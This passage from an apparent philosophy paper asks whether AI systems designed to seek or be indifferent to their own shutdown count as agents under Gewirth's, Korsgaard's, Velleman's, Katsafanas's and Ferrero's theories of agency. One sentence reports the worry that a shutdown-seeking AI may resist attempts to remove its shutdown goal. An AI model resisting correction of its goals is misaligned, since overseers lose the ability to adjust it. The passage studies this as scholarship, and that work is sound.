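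Regan accepts part of this. Actions take time, so anyone with a purpose has to care about having certain abilities in the near future. But their present purpose determines which ones. Regan says that it is easy to slide from caring about the future to caring about whatever purposes one may have in it, but that nothing in the idea of agency justifies this.

He traces the mistake to two claims that are easy to confuse:

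1. Whatever an agent's purposes are, she thinks those purposes good.
2. Every agent thinks, "My purposes are good, whatever they are or might have been."

Regan accepts that people would want different things if their commitments changed, but denies that they must now want their changed selves to get those things. A woman who votes Green knows that if she became a Conservative, she would want the Conservatives to win. It does not follow that she wants them to win now, or that she hopes they would win if she were ever converted. She may hope that her friends would talk her out of it. Likewise, Zeke can admit that if he followed Marduk, he would want to be free to worship Marduk, and add that he would be wrong.

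Gewirth objects that Zeke may not rely on his belief in Baal, since the argument can use only what follows from the concept of action. Regan answers that this restriction applies to Gewirth, not to Zeke. Gewirth promised to show what every agent must accept, and Zeke is an agent who never agreed to set aside his beliefs about Baal.

Gewirth sometimes puts the point in terms of an agent's "well-being as an agent", which he says consists mainly in her general abilities rather than her particular aims. His example is smoking, which people may prefer even though it is bad for them. Regan replies that a dancer can sensibly give up smoking because it harms her dancing. But if she gave it up to protect her ability to pursue purposes she does not yet have, she should probably give up dancing too, since the training stops her from developing many other abilities. He also imagines a woman whose one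 final aim is to stop the Three Gorges Dam in China. She wants the abilities that might help her oppose it, now or later, but she has no reason to want the ability to promote it, and her own well-being is not among her basic concerns.

Regan presented an earlier version of this argument at a conference, where a common reaction was that it relied too much on zealots and that Gewirth could easily adjust his theory. Regan concedes that a more ordinary person has many projects, expects to acquire others and will want the freedom to pursue them. But there will usually be some projects that even she does not want the freedom to pursue. His example is Zelda, who worships Baal but thinks she might one day be persuaded to worship Marduk, and wants to be free to do so. She thinks she could come to worship Dagon only if she were brainwashed or lost her mind, and she has no wish to protect that possibility.

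A last defense of Gewirth is that anyone can be mistaken, so if Zelda cares about reasoning well, perhaps she must want to be free to act on any belief she may later reach. Regan replies that she could be mistaken later as well. She may reasonably think that if she ever turned to Dagon, it would more likely be through a grave error than through a discovery. He concludes that Gewirth can reach his conclusion only by assuming an agent who wants to be free to pursue her future projects, whatever they turn out to be. Many people don't want that, so the argument would no longer show what all agents must accept.

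### When the only goal ends with the agent

Bauhn quotes a passage in which Gewirth contrasts the freedom every agent needs with an agent's "particular, dispensable desires". The contrast makes sense for a mountaineer, who could take up sailing instead, but much less sense for a shutdown-seeking agent that cannot give up its only final goal.

A goal that designers mean to be fixed may still change. Goldstein and Robinson point out that human beings sometimes change their basic desires, on a whim or deliberately, as when they fight an addiction. An AI that could do this might lose its wish to be shut down. They also warn that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. It would then be treating its possible later purposes as a threat, much as Zeke might welcome a compulsion that stopped him from ever turning to Marduk. The prospective-agent reply would therefore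 fail both for a machine whose goal is fixed and for one that knew its goal might change and wanted to prevent this.

Even if Gewirth is right that every agent must care about being able to pursue its later purposes, an agent could have this concern without wanting to go on existing. People who travel a lot often buy insurance that covers any trip they take that year, but the policy gives them no reason to book a flight. In the same way, an agent may want to have its freedom and abilities if it is still running next year, without wanting to be running next year. Its concern for later purposes is conditional, like Zeke's worship. This concern would give a shutdown-indifferent agent a reason to keep its options open while it exists, but no reason to prolong its existence.

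The appeal to error works better against a purpose like Joan's than against Zelda's. If Zelda gives up the right to worship Dagon and later regrets it, she may be able to get the right back, but a permanent shutdown leaves no chance to correct a mistake. So an agent that believes being off would be good, but knows it could be wrong, has some reason to reconsider before acting.

But this applies only if the agent wants to find out what is really good and would give up its goal if the goal turned out not to be good. A shutdown-seeking agent need not want this. If it simply wants to be off, it can be wrong about whether the button works, but it has no further question about its goal that it needs more time to answer. Even an agent that wants to get the answer right needs to stay on only while further thinking is likely to help. Once it is confident enough, it has no more reason to wait than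 Zelda has to try worshipping Dagon.

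## Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity and one's own life

Regan's Zeke worships Baal because he thinks Baal deserves it. Christine Korsgaard would ask what makes Baal's commands a reason for Zeke to do anything. While Gewirth starts from what an agent needs for its purposes, she starts from the agent's belief that its purposes are worth pursuing, and argues that anyone who believes this must also value himself. If she is right, a machine that treats its own shutdown as worth pursuing thereby values itself. She also has a separate argument about living things, whose function, on her account, is to go on being what they are.

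### From having reasons to valuing oneself

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) starts from a difference between human beings and other animals. An animal that wants something goes after it, but a person can notice her desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Once she has asked, she needs an answer before she can go ahead. A nurse who wants to go home at the end of a long shift, for example, may decide to stay when a patient rings because she is a nurse. Korsgaard calls being a nurse a practical identity, which is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Most people have several, such as being a parent, a friend or a member of a religion.

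Stern and Watts (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, reconstruct the argument in eight steps. In a shorter form, it goes like this:

1. An agent that reflects can act only on what it takes to be a reason.
2. It takes something to be a reason because of some practical identity that it values.
3. No practical identity is valuable just as such. The agent can value one only because it supplies reasons to live by.
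4. Having reasons to live by matters to the agent only if it values its life as a rational agent.
5. To value that life is to value its own humanity.

The nurse could resign and take up carpentry, so her reasons don't ultimately come from being a nurse. But she needs some identity as long as she acts for reasons, and Korsgaard concludes that she must value being the sort of creature that needs one. Korsgaard, like Kant, uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose ends through reason, so a machine could in principle have it.

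She presents this as an updated version of one of Kant's arguments. We treat the things we want as good, although nothing in the things themselves makes them good. They matter because they matter to us, so we must think that we matter.

Korsgaard's argument establishes at most what an agent must think about itself. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, quotes her admission that an outside observer can say only that people find themselves valuable. Korsgaard compares value to the colours a person sees, which nobody could find by looking inside that person's skull. Her argument is enough for the worth reading, which concerns how an agent must regard itself.

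### Whether the source of value must have value

Critics object that something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself. Illness makes medicine worth having, but nobody values illness for that reason, and a monarch who confers a knighthood need not be a knight. Stern reports a similar doubt from the philosopher John Skorupski, who asks why there could not be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. Stern answers for Korsgaard that it is just as mysterious how things could have value in themselves. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on her case against realism, the view that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. Stern thinks one form of the argument works but admits that it relies heavily on that case.

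Kerstein (2001), in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, holds that neither Kant's version nor the updated one succeeds. One of his targets is the claim that anyone who denies the value of humanity is left with no reason to do anything. In Korsgaard's account of Kant, an end is good only if one person can achieve it without preventing others from achieving it too. Kerstein imagines Fran, who wants to be the sole winner of an accordion competition and the first and only wife of her co-worker Ron. Neither end is good in this sense, but Kerstein finds no proof that Fran would be irrational to think she had reasons to pursue them. (Being shut down passes this test easily, since one machine's being off does not stop another from being off.)

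Kerstein also considers an environmentalist who thinks that preserving as many species as possible is unconditionally good. The environmentalist can explain why her ends are good without mentioning her power to choose them. She could even think that the species would matter just as much if nobody were left to choose anything.

Stern and Watts worry that Korsgaard's argument proves too much. Following Kierkegaard, they say that something has absolute value for a person if her life would have no meaning without it. A teacher can value teaching for its own sake and still be right to give it up, so teaching need not have absolute value for her. But Korsgaard has to give humanity absolute value, because on her account nothing else could matter to an agent who didn't value it. A martyr seems to value her own rational agency only relatively, since she gives it up for God or a revolution. Korsgaard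 could answer that we can question the value of any end except rational agency itself. Stern and Watts reply that questioning an end requires an actual reason to doubt it, and that a question we can't escape may still not be the most important one.

A shutdown-seeking agent resembles the martyr, except that it gives up its agency for no further cause. It is a problem for step 4 because it has a reason to act but does not value its life as a rational agent, except perhaps as a means to ending that life. So either step 4 is false of this agent, or "life" in that step refers only to its present power of choice. Korsgaard's definition of a practical identity has the same ambiguity. People who find their actions worth undertaking usually find their lives worth living too, but a machine earning access to its shutdown button finds its actions worth undertaking because they will end its existence.

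Korsgaard holds that keeping one's most important identities can matter more than staying alive. She writes that to violate them is "to be for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". On her view, an obligation is unconditional when an agent would rather die than lose the part of her identity that is at stake.

Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, reports another objection, from the Kant scholar Paul Guyer. Even if an agent must value something to be an agent, one can still ask why it should care about being an agent. This is close to Enoch's question about shmagents.

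### Treating one's own shutdown as worth pursuing

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats her own interests as mattering just because they are hers already values herself. She no longer relies on the general claim that the condition of all value must be valuable. Whether her argument covers a shutdown-seeking agent depends on why the agent thinks being off is worth pursuing.

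A shutdown-seeking machine may never reflect on its reasons for acting. Perhaps it ranks outcomes by whether it ends up off and acts on the ranking, much as animals, in Korsgaard's view, act on their desires. Korsgaard counts animals as agents because they can move under the control of their own minds, but she thinks that only rational beings must claim to be ends in themselves. If an unreflective machine has a mind at all, it would be an agent that does not value itself. It would refute the claim that every agent must value itself, but not Korsgaard's own claim, which is about agents that reflect.

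Suppose the agent does ask, and answers that its wanting to be off is reason enough. On Korsgaard's account, it then values itself. Similarly, a man may insist on having no gravestone and expect his family to respect the wish because it is his. He thinks that he matters, even though he wants no trace of himself left behind.

The agent might instead answer that being off is good whether or not anyone wants it. Like Kerstein's environmentalist, it would then have a reason that does not depend on its own wishes. But it would have as much reason to shut down other machines as to shut down itself. It is hard to see why only its own shutdown should be good in this way, so a reflective agent that cares only about its own shutdown probably does meet Korsgaard's condition. It may meet the condition better than Zeke does, since he thinks the rituals matter because of Baal and not because he wants to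 perform them.

A shutdown-seeking agent can therefore value itself, but this gives it no reason to stay on. *Valuing Our Humanity* distinguishes two ways of valuing the power to choose one's ends. One can treat it as a valuable property, the way a person who values her intelligence avoids drugs that would damage her brain. Or one can treat it as a standing, like citizenship, which gives its holder the right to vote. Korsgaard thinks Kant's argument concerns a standing, the right to decide that something is worth pursuing. She then asks why a human being should not have the standing to confer value on her own death, provided she breaches no other duty. She does not defend Kant's ban on suicide, which she thinks treats humanity as a valuable thing that one must not throw away.

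Korsgaard wants to keep some other duties that Kant thought people owe to themselves, such as developing their talents and avoiding drunkenness. She proposes that people should value the standing itself, as a role to perform well. Developing one's talents is then like being a well-informed voter, and staying sober is like not going to the polls drunk.

A shutdown-seeking agent could accept this. It would have reason to keep its judgement clear while it still had choices to make. But it could still seek shutdown, just as a person can take every vote seriously and still decide to give up her citizenship. Korsgaard also speaks of "preserving our rational powers", which raises the question of how long an agent must preserve them. The comparison with voting suggests that it must do so only for as long as it intends to keep making choices.

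Korsgaard thinks that choosing something commits one's future self. Someone who decides to write a book commits herself to working on it even on days when she would rather not, and she can drop the project only by deciding that it isn't worth the effort. This gives her a stake in her future, but only for as long as the book takes. Similarly, a machine that chooses to work for ten steps to earn access to its shutdown button commits itself only for those ten steps.

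She adds that anyone who values something must be ready to act differently because of it in some imaginable circumstance. By this test, Thornley's neutral agent does not value its continued agency, since it would never give up a paperclip for a longer life. But it could value itself in Korsgaard's sense, if it thought paperclips worth making just because it wanted them.

### Rejecting all value

So far the argument shows at most that an agent must value its humanity if it values anything. In *El origen del valor y el alcance de la obligación*, a Spanish translation from the longer book version of the lectures, Korsgaard admits that she has not yet said why we must value anything. She promises an answer in the fourth lecture, which the 1992 series did not include.

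Korsgaard (1996) opens her lecture *The origin of value and the scope of obligation* with remarks by Wittgenstein. He writes that if suicide is allowed then everything is allowed, and calls it "so to speak, the elementary sin", but then asks whether suicide might be neither good nor evil in itself. Korsgaard plans to go on to discuss pain, the moral standing of animals, the biological sources of value and finally normative scepticism, the doubt that we have reason to do anything at all. She believes that all value comes from valuing ourselves, and if so, ending one's life might look like rejecting all value. That would explain why Wittgenstein's remarks interest her, though his closing question leaves the matter open.

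But a shutdown-seeking agent doesn't reject all value. It thinks shutdown is worth pursuing, and it may work hard to get it. In a passage that Stern quotes, Korsgaard says that anyone who doubts whether reasons exist should try making a choice, which she thinks will remove the doubt. The agent makes such a choice whenever it takes on a task to reach its shutdown button.

Someone who really valued nothing might be more like Maria von Herbert, a correspondent of Kant's. As Langton (2007) describes her, she is indifferent to everything, feels a vast emptiness inside and around her, finds herself superfluous and wonders whether her life is worth living. Korsgaard could point out that Maria's loss of interest in the world and her loss of any sense of her own worth go together, as we would expect from the argument, but one case cannot show that they must. Even Maria has not stopped minding altogether,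 since she finds the emptiness intolerable.

An agent that consistently rejected all value would have no reason to seek its own shutdown either. If it did nothing, it would not be acting, so it would not be a counterexample to a claim about agents. If it sought shutdown, it would be treating at least shutdown as worth pursuing.

### The form of a living thing

Korsgaard bases her argument about life on Aristotle's idea of form, the arrangement of parts that lets a thing do its job. The form of a house is the arrangement of walls and roof that keeps the weather out. A living thing has what she calls a self-maintaining form, because its parts have the job of maintaining and reproducing it. The living thing's own job is "just to keep on being what it is".

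Animals do this partly through sensation. An animal that needs food becomes hungry, finds the hunger unpleasant and looks for something to eat. Korsgaard describes pain as the unreflective rejection of a threat to one's identity, and obligation as the reflective rejection of such a threat.

She then applies this to human beings, arguing that a person's human identity depends on her animal nature, so she can value nothing unless she values her animal nature. This comes closer to the continuation reading than anything in the argument about humanity does, because on her account an animal's nature is to keep itself going.

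But the fact that everything a person values depends on her animal nature doesn't show that she must value that nature. Joan must be alive to want to be dead, but she need not value being alive. Korsgaard could instead argue from her later account of valuing. People treat their hunger and pain as reasons to act simply because they are the ones who feel them, and in doing so they treat their animal selves as mattering. This is true of most people, and it may be true of Joan when she reaches for a blanket, but the argument doesn't extend to a machine that has never felt hunger or pain.

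Korsgaard's account of form has different implications for an artefact whose function includes ending itself. A soluble stitch holds a wound closed for a few weeks and then dissolves, and a fuse protects the wiring in a house by melting. A shutdown-seeking agent is far more complicated, but its abilities also serve to end its own operation.

It would be strange to call a shutdown-seeking agent defective for shutting itself down, just as it would be strange to call a dissolvable stitch defective for dissolving. Korsgaard's view of what is good for a creature supports this. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she denies that a pig would be better off as Socrates, because poetry is not good for pigs, and she thinks it makes no sense to judge animals by standards that apply only to humans. An animal that refused all food would be failing at what animals do, but a shutdown-seeking machine that shuts itself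 down at the first opportunity is doing what it is organised to do.

Whether the machine is a counterexample depends on whether it is alive. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in defining a living thing by its self-maintaining form, and she says that to call life a value is "almost a tautology". If self-maintenance is part of what "living" means, the machine isn't alive, so it isn't a counterexample to her claim about living things. She also mentions Hobbes's suggestion that if being alive is just being a self-moving object, then watches and engines have an artificial life. On Hobbes's definition, the machine would be a living thing without a self-maintaining form, and Korsgaard's claim would be false.

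Her claim therefore does not cover the machine. This means the machine is not a counterexample to what she says about living things, but it also makes her claim much less useful to a constitutivist, who needs a conclusion about every agent. To reach that conclusion from her claim, one would have to show that every agent is alive in Aristotle's sense. Korsgaard describes an agent as something that can move under the control of its own mind, which does not require being alive in that sense.

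One could try to close the gap by arguing that an agent must be unified to act at all, but this supports only the means reading. Korsgaard connects integrity with being one thing, and thinks that living up to one's standards makes someone a single person. A system whose parts worked against each other certainly could not carry out a plan, but an agent has to stay unified only until its plan is finished.

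An agent's motives need not serve its survival either. Hunger leads an animal to do what keeps it alive, but the negative rewards that Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied lead an agent to seek its own shutdown.

### Velleman on trading oneself away

Even if an agent can aim at its own end, doing so might be wrong. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman (1999) argues that it is wrong for people to end their lives for certain reasons. The essay is about assisted suicide, but it begins with a dinner at which another philosopher defended his right to smoke and die early. Velleman, who was starting a year of chemotherapy, felt insulted. He later concluded that he had been offended by the assumption that an early death mattered only as a loss that enough pleasure could make up for.

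Velleman's argument depends on distinguishing what is good for a person from the value of the person herself. He borrows from Stephen Darwall the idea that what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for her sake. People who come to hate themselves often stop caring whether life treats them well, and Velleman thinks this makes sense, because what is good for a person matters only if she matters. On his view, if she ends her life to gain a benefit or escape a harm, she gives up what made the benefit or harm worth caring about.

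Like Kant, Velleman calls the value of a person dignity. The philosopher Frances Kamm had suggested that someone in unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman answers that a person cannot accept or decline her dignity as she could an honor, and cannot weigh it against her interests. Nobody has the right to sell herself into slavery, however good the terms, and he thinks ending one's life for a benefit is wrong for the same reason.

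Velleman thinks death may be justified when someone can no longer live with dignity, so his argument is not a general ban on suicide. Dignity requires respect, but he holds that respecting people does not necessarily mean keeping them alive. In Kamm's example, pain has become the sole focus of a patient's life, so she can no longer choose any end except relief. Velleman suspects that death is justified there because she has already lost her dignity, not because relief is worth more than dignity.

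Velleman's objection applies more clearly to some shutdown-seeking agents than to others. An agent that wants to stop because its rewards are negative resembles a person who wants to escape a harm. If it had the dignity of a person, it would be doing what Velleman condemns. But an agent whose final goal is to be off is not trying to gain or escape anything by shutting down. Getting what it wants need not benefit it, because Velleman distinguishes what is good for someone from what she has reason to care about, since people can rationally care about making sacrifices for others.

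One could try to extend Velleman's objection to this agent. He criticises self-destructive behaviour for disregarding the agent's value, and ending oneself for no benefit might seem to disregard it even more completely. He notes that honour guards destroy tattered flags out of respect, but burning a new flag on a whim would not be respectful. The extension seems plausible for an agent that has dignity, but it needs the further premise that one may not destroy something with dignity unless doing so expresses respect for it. Velleman argues only against ending one's life for benefits or to escape harms.

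Velleman's argument applies less to a shutdown-indifferent agent, since it does not trade its existence for anything. It just won't give anything up to prolong its existence, and Velleman does not say that dignity requires people to live as long as possible.

He also argues that we cannot avoid presupposing the value of persons. Anyone who justifies a death as good for the person who dies assumes that this person matters, because otherwise what is good for that person would not matter. But a shutdown-seeking agent need not claim that being off is good for it. If it merely wants to be off, it has not presupposed anything about its own worth.

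Even a successful argument of this kind would give us a norm against self-destruction without showing that agents cannot aim at it. Velleman condemns ending one's life for certain reasons, which assumes that people can act for those reasons. His norm is therefore compatible with the existence of agents that do not value their own agency.

A constitutivist could reply that an agent that violates its own dignity is wrong not to value its agency, and so is not a counterexample. But the relevant mistake is about what acting commits the agent to, and an agent could fully understand what it is to act and still be morally at fault for ending its existence. Velleman derives his norm from the value of persons, and a constitutivist would have to derive it from the nature of action instead. His argument doesn't use his own theory of action, on which all action aims at self-understanding.

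## Theories on which agency has an aim other than its own continuation

Some constitutivists compare action to chess, in which the aim is checkmate. Checkmate ends the game, so a player who pursues it is trying to end her own playing. Similarly, if action has a constitutive aim, as these constitutivists believe, that aim need not be to keep acting. Some of them have proposed aims that an agent could achieve while ending its own existence.

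### Making sense to oneself

In *Responses to Critics* (2014), Velleman illustrates his theory of action with someone crying uncontrollably. After a while she collects herself and decides to have a good cry. At first, the crying comes only from her grief. Later it also depends on her knowing what she is sad about and seeing that it makes sense to cry. If she had been unable to think of anything to cry about, she would have wondered why she was crying, and her tears would have dried up. Velleman thinks this is why the later crying is an action, while the earlier crying merely happened to her. A machine's deliberate shutdown differs from a power failure in much the same way.

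On this view, every action aims at self-understanding as well as at whatever else the agent wants. Grief is still the crying woman's main motive, and her drive to understand herself can only support or oppose it. Katsafanas illustrates this with the example of wanting a cup of coffee. He would understand what he was doing if he poured himself a cup, but not if he poured the pot down the sink. His desire to know what he is doing is therefore supposed to lead him to expect that he will pour a cup, and then to do what he expects. Velleman thinks this explains how people usually know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. The theory is controversial, and Katsafanas thinks it relies on a more substantial account of action than Velleman admits.

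Suppose that a shutdown-seeking agent translates contracts for ten days in return for access to its shutdown button. On the tenth day, its users unlock the button. The agent wants only to be off and knows that the button will turn it off, so it expects to press the button and does. It could fully explain this action, but it would find an eleventh day of translating much harder to explain, since more translating would not serve its only goal. Velleman's standard therefore recommends shutdown for this agent rather than merely permitting it. Silverstein's remark that "sometimes what makes the most sense is to stop making sense" makes the same point about Velleman's theory in general.

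One might object that an agent that is off understands nothing, so an agent that aims at self-understanding should want to stay on. An answer can be drawn from Velleman's reply to a critic, Phil Clark. A rational believer aims to believe things only if they are true, not to collect as many truths as possible. Similarly, an agent aims to do things only if they make sense, not to do as many sensible things as it can. This aim gives it no reason to keep acting, just as being determined never to lie gives someone no reason to keep talking.

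In Velleman's theory, the aim of doing what makes sense does not by itself give an agent a reason to stop, although stopping would guarantee that it never again did anything senseless. The agent needs some other motive for an action before the question of whether the action makes sense can arise. The shutdown-seeking agent has a motive to stop because it wants to be off, but an agent that wanted only to collect coins would have none.

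Velleman also thinks that the aim of self-understanding justifies itself. Katsafanas reports his argument that people who ask why they should have this aim are asking to understand themselves, and so are already pursuing it. If he is right, an agent may have a reason to keep the aim for as long as it is an agent. That doesn't give it a reason to remain an agent, just as having good reason to look both ways before crossing any road doesn't give someone a reason to cross more roads.

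The theory also leaves room for shutdown-indifferent agents. Thornley's neutral agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so both choices make equal sense to it. On Velleman's account, it could decide by expecting to choose one of them. An agent that remembers its past choices might come to think of itself as the kind that chooses long lives, and a short one would then make less sense to it. But this would be a preference for acting in character, and an agent that had often chosen short lives would have the same reason to choose another short one.

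If a shutdown-seeking machine had no drive to understand itself, Velleman would have to deny that it acts. His reason would be the missing drive rather than the wish to be shut down, so he would have to say the same about a machine that lacked the drive but fought every attempt to turn it off.

### Approving of one's actions and overcoming resistance

Katsafanas argues that action has two constitutive aims. One, which he calls agential activity, is to act in a way that one approves of and would still approve of if one knew more about one's motives. He contrasts deliberately snubbing someone with avoiding that person out of an anxiety one has not noticed. A man who discovered the anxiety might stop approving of the avoidance. A shutdown-seeking agent can easily achieve this aim, because it presses its shutdown button out of a desire to be off and already knows that this is its motive.

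The other aim is to encounter and overcome resistance. Katsafanas says he wants to face and overcome difficulties in writing his chapter, not merely to have written it. He bases this aim on Nietzsche's idea of a drive, which seeks a kind of activity and treats particular objects as occasions for it. An aggressive drive, for example, seeks aggressive activity, and defeating one opponent does not satisfy it permanently. People with drives therefore keep seeking new resistance to overcome "rather than the attainment of definite states".

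The aim of overcoming resistance fits a shutdown-seeking agent badly. The agent seeks a definite state, being off, and would presumably like the button to be as easy to press as possible. Once it is off, it will have nothing left to overcome. Katsafanas holds that agents have reason to do what gives them opportunities to overcome resistance, so an agent with this aim seems to have some reason to stay on.

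Katsafanas's theory comes close to the view that agency aims at its own continuation, but for him an agent would value its future only for the difficulties it might contain. If it expected everything to be easy from now on, this aim would give it no reason to continue. Katsafanas also says that the reasons an agent gets from a constitutive aim need not outweigh its other reasons.

A more basic problem is that Katsafanas's argument for this aim may not cover every agent. He presents the claim about drives as a fact about human motivation, and a machine that ranks outcomes by whether it ends up shut down may not have drives. Katsafanas could say that such a machine does not really act, but he would need an argument that does not start from human psychology.

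His theory even allows for an agent that objects to its own agency. He thinks that if every action aims at overcoming resistance, an agent that understands this can be fully coherent only by approving of that aim or by deploring action as such. An agent that deplored action as such would have an obvious reason to seek its own shutdown. The machine that Goldstein and Robinson propose, however, can want to be off without objecting to action.

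### Leaving agency by exercising it

Ferrero assumes only that agents can guide their conduct by what they take to be reasons, and can ask for and give reasons. From this he argues, without defending any particular constitutive aim, that an agent who decides to end her agency is still subject to the standards of agency.

An agent who wonders whether to end her agency is looking for a good enough reason, as the standards of agency require. If she decides to end it, she has to remain an agent until she has done so. Her exit is then "the culmination of an exercise of rational agency". Ferrero applies this to temporary exits too, such as taking the steps necessary to fall asleep. A permanent exit need not coincide with death, because a person could fall into a permanent coma or become a creature that acts only on impulse.

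A shutdown-seeking agent fits this pattern. It compares trying to shut down now with working first to improve its chances of shutting down. If it chooses to work, it has to stay focused on the work, and it would fail by its own standards if it played chess instead. When it presses the shutdown button, it takes the best means to its end. It ceases to be an agent without having violated any standard of agency, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that these standards bind every agent.

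Ferrero thinks that leaving agency would be paradoxical in one case, when an agent discovers that she has no reason at all to be an agent. He thinks she ought then to give up agency as an unjustified activity, so she must immediately stop responding to reasons. But anything she did to comply would itself be a response to a reason, and so "one intentional action too many".

A shutdown-seeking agent that is working to reach its button avoids the paradox, because it has a good reason to be an agent for the time being. A machine that a timer is certain to switch off in a minute, whatever it does, is a harder case, because its agency is of no use to it during that minute. But Ferrero moves too quickly from having no reason to do something to having a reason not to do it. A man who finds that he has no reason to hum does not have to stop humming, and the machine can likewise remain an agent while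 it waits for the timer.

### Whether Joan must value being alive

Regan argues that Joan, who wants to be dead, need not value being alive even as a means. This may seem to conflict with Ferrero's claim that an agent must sustain her agency until she has carried out her decision. Joan has to be alive to sustain her agency, so one might think she must value being alive at least until then.

But a person can be committed to continuing an activity without valuing being in a position to do it. A juror has to keep following the evidence until the trial is over. She need not value being on the jury, and she may be delighted if the judge discharges her halfway through. Once discharged, she no longer has to listen and has not failed in her duty.

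Ferrero's requirement is similar: an agent must keep acting for as long as her decision requires, and the requirement lapses if the decision no longer requires anything. While a shutdown-seeking agent still has work to do, it therefore has a reason to protect the abilities it needs. But if a technician permanently switches the agent off before it has finished, nothing remains for it to carry out, so it has not broken its commitment. Regan can agree with Ferrero on both points.

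Ferrero writes of someone asking whether she should be an agent: "As an agent, she cares about her participation in agency." If this means that she lets the standards of agency guide her, it is also true of Joan, but if it means that she wants to be an agent, Joan is a counterexample. Ferrero's argument needs only the first, weaker claim, since the standards apply to an agent because she is deliberating, whether or not she wants to be one. He also accepts that her deliberation might not turn up any reason to be an agent, so he can hardly assume from the start that she values being one.

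### Why a shutdown-seeking agent is not a shmagent

Enoch's shmagent and the shutdown-seeking agent both seem indifferent to agency, but in different ways. The shmagent does not care about the standards of agency. In a speech that Ferrero quotes, it tells the constitutivist to "classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and says it is perfectly happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. A shutdown-seeking agent does care whether its conduct counts as taking the means to its end, at least in the sense that it will change course if its conduct doesn't. If its shutdown button is behind a lock, it looks for the key. It doesn't care about continuing to be an agent, except as a means to its end, whereas a shmagent might be content to go on as it is for centuries.

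Enoch's objection also requires a non-agent to ask why he should be an agent. A shutdown-seeking agent instead asks whether to remain one. Silverstein treats this as an ordinary question about what to do, like whether to jump on a grenade to save one's comrades.

In another version of Enoch's objection, the shmagent admits that it cannot avoid taking part in agency but does so half-heartedly and "under protest". Ferrero replies with the example of a chess player forced to play at gunpoint. She copies the moves of a real player, but she isn't trying to win, and would cheat or walk away as soon as it suited her. She can pretend to play chess because she has some purpose outside the game. Nobody can pretend to be an agent in this way, because pretending also requires a purpose. A shutdown-seeking agent works only so that it can stop, and might well prefer not to have to work for its shutdown,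 but it isn't pretending to pursue its goal and may pursue it very hard.

*New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler, 2019) defends Ferrero's reply against several critics but argues that a more sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons without being an agent. If such a being is possible, constitutivists have a serious problem. The shutdown-seeking agent does not add to that problem, because once it stops being an agent it no longer has reasons of any kind.

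### The loss of self-preservation

Constitutivists who rely on self-understanding, or on Ferrero's general account of agency, can therefore accept shutdown-seeking agents, but they must then give up deriving self-preservation from the nature of agency. They cannot say that an agent that lets someone switch it off misunderstands what it is to act, or that every agent must value its existence and so must claim a right to go on existing.

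These theories can still explain why most people have reason to protect their lives. Someone who loves her children and is halfway through building a house would be baffled if she stopped caring whether she lived, and on Velleman's theory this gives her a reason to take care of herself. An agent with different motives may not have such a reason.

This loss matters more to some constitutivists than to others. According to Katsafanas, Velleman claims only that his theory supports norms that "favor morality without guaranteeing or requiring it", so he never promised a duty of self-preservation. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* describes two views that assume even less, James Dreier's view that agents are disposed to follow a rule of taking the means to what they want, and Michael Smith's view that the function of an agent is to realise its desires. A shutdown-seeking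 agent that reaches its shutdown button does very well by either standard, since it has satisfied its only desire. Smith adds that an agent functioning at its best would also have certain desires that favour moral conduct, but he needs a further argument for that.

Evan Tiffany objects that the kind of agency nobody can deliberately opt out of is too thin to support strong norms. Leffler replies that this begs the question against constitutivists such as Korsgaard, who argue that agency involves much more. The reply is fair as a general defence of constitutivism, but it doesn't help show that agents must value their own continuation. Ferrero's argument that one can leave agency only by exercising it relies only on the ability to act on reasons, and a shutdown-seeking agent could have that ability without valuing its future.

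A constitutivist could instead define an agent as something that acts to keep itself going, but this would assume the conclusion. Katsafanas gives the example of defining driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws. It is then easy to prove that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but the proof is of no interest because people can drive without meaning to obey the law. The proposed definition of agency has the same fault. It excludes a machine that plans for ten days, repairs its own memory and bargains with its users to earn its shutdown, even though that machine looks at least as much like an agent as someone speeding through a red light looks like a driver.

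## Whether systems built to end or ignore their own existence are agents

A constitutivist who denies that a shutdown-seeking machine is an agent needs a reason other than its goal of being shut down. Possible reasons are that developers gave the machine this goal and that it may be unable to change the goal or reflect on it. Whether any of these rules out agency depends on how much agency requires.

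### Thin and demanding accounts of agency

On the thinnest account, an agent is a system that chooses whatever best serves a goal. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as something that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, instead describe agency through seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They do not include survival, and they are willing to call a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent of a very modest kind.

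An account this thin might count too many things as agents, since one could say that a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is cold. List answers that we should see a system as making choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than a description without choices. A thermostat fails this test, and so does a simple chess program, because a fixed rule that maps each position to a move explains what it does equally well.

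Some shutdown-seeking systems would fail List's test too. If a machine sits next to its shutdown button and presses it whenever someone turns it on, we can explain everything it does without mentioning what it wants. But if a machine translates contracts one day, repairs software the next, and looks for a key when it finds the button locked, the best explanation is that it wants to be off and expects these steps to get it there. Similarly, a rule might be enough to explain what a shutdown-indifferent system does in a tiny maze, but probably not what one does when it runs a factory.

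Predictably pressing the button in the end does not prevent the machine from being an agent. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink.

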